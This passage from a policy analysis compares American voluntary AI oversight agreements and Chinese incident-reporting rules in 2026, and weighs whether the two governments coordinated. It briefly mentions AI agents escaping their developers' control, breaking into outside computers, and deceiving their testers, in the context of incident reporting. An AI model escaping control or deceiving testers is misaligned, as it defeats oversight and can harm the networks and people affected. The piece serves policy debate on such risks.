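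This bodes badly for parallel limits on AI capabilities, because China is behind, as the Soviet Union was in 1964, and many American officials want to keep it there. It bodes much better for steps each side would take for its own protection, such as requiring companies to report an AI agent that has escaped their control.

### American measures in 2026

In 2026, the US government built its AI oversight system mostly from agreements with companies. On 5 May, eight days before Trump's visit to Beijing began, news broke that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give officials early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would check the models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release.

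The executive order of 2 June kept early access voluntary. The White House said the order aimed to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and maintain American leadership.

The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it for the sake of the American public, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The secrecy also matters for diplomacy, because Chinese officials can't be reassured by safeguards they can't see or copy thresholds that haven't been published.

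The company accord came on 29 September, four days after the White House published its fact sheet on Xi's visit. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump. On 3 December the White House gave the accord its first dates, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026):

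| Deadline | Step | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The same six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls | Due under the accord |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. So in the first weeks, an auditor could confirm that a safety team exists but would have no common standard to judge it by.

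Outsiders can check the December steps only if the companies name their auditors and describe their teams. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk its reputation. The government has some leverage as a customer, though. In May the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. Officials could make such work depend on a good audit, but the accord doesn't require them to.

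### Chinese rules

China relies more on binding rules, and the main ones that bear on AI accidents were in force before the 2026 talks began.

| In force from | Measure | What it requires or provides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | A security assessment and registration for public services that can influence opinion |
| 1 November 2025 | Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Serious incidents reported within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure |
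| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | State support for AI research, and stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision |

In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies also published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that discusses the danger of AI escaping human control. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, covering emotional dependence and users at risk of suicide. All of this counts as AI *anquan*, and most of it has little to do with what Bessent wanted to discuss in Shenzhen.

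In late August 2026, the regulator warned about extreme loss of control, a concern closer to the American agenda. The warning came just after the disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, which is enough to explain it. Unlike the American accord, the warning also doesn't require developers to do anything by a particular date.

The reporting rule is the most useful of these measures for the incident channel. It covers damage to networks and data from attacks, faults and other causes. It would probably apply if an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's computers and did serious harm, but probably not if a model deceived its testers without harming a network.

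American rules set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatened lives. Beijing might therefore learn of an incident in China the same afternoon, while an American developer could still be within its legal deadline two weeks after one in California. Nobody designed the two rules to fit together, so an official who answers the incident channel would have to work with this difference in timing.

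### Did the governments coordinate any of this?

There is very little sign that they did. The Chinese rules and the American testing agreements of 5 May predate the dialogue. The June order came two weeks after Beijing confirmed the dialogue but more than three months before its first session.

The accord is the hardest case to judge because it followed Xi's visit so closely. One piece of evidence for a link is the American proposal, made before the visit, that laboratories in both countries share threat information and police themselves. An accord under which American companies create safety teams and hire auditors looks like the American half of such a plan.

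But no matching Chinese commitment is known. The eight results on Beijing's September list include no promise about company safety teams, and neither government is known to have tied the accord to the dialogue. Domestic public pressure for regulation that month is also enough to explain the accord. If Trump wanted to answer that pressure without new regulation, a voluntary accord was the natural way to do it, whether or not Xi had visited. The talks probably didn't produce the accord, though American negotiators could use it as an example in later talks.

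The same caution applies to any Chinese rule that follows. Both governments read the same reports about rogue agents, so two rules on the subject a few weeks apart would be weak evidence of a connection. Matching details that the governments were unlikely to choose independently would be better evidence, such as the same threshold for a serious incident, reporting deadline or start date. It would be better still if an official cited the other country's rule as a reason.

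Negotiators who expect parallel measures could ask for such a detail in advance. For example, each government could require its developers to report within four hours when one of their AI agents breaks into outside computers. China already uses that deadline for serious network incidents, and Washington could adopt a number more easily than a phrase. Each government could announce the rule alone, using its own term for the technology. Victims would sometimes discover a break-in themselves, which would give each side an occasional independent check on whether the other's companies were reporting. American companies provided a similar check on Chinese hackers after 2015.

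They would also need to settle what happens if one side doesn't send a report. A modest penalty that the other side can apply and later lift, such as suspending the exchange of testing methods, would be more believable than a threat to end the whole trade truce. If the truce collapsed over soybeans or chips, a penalty tied to it would disappear for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.
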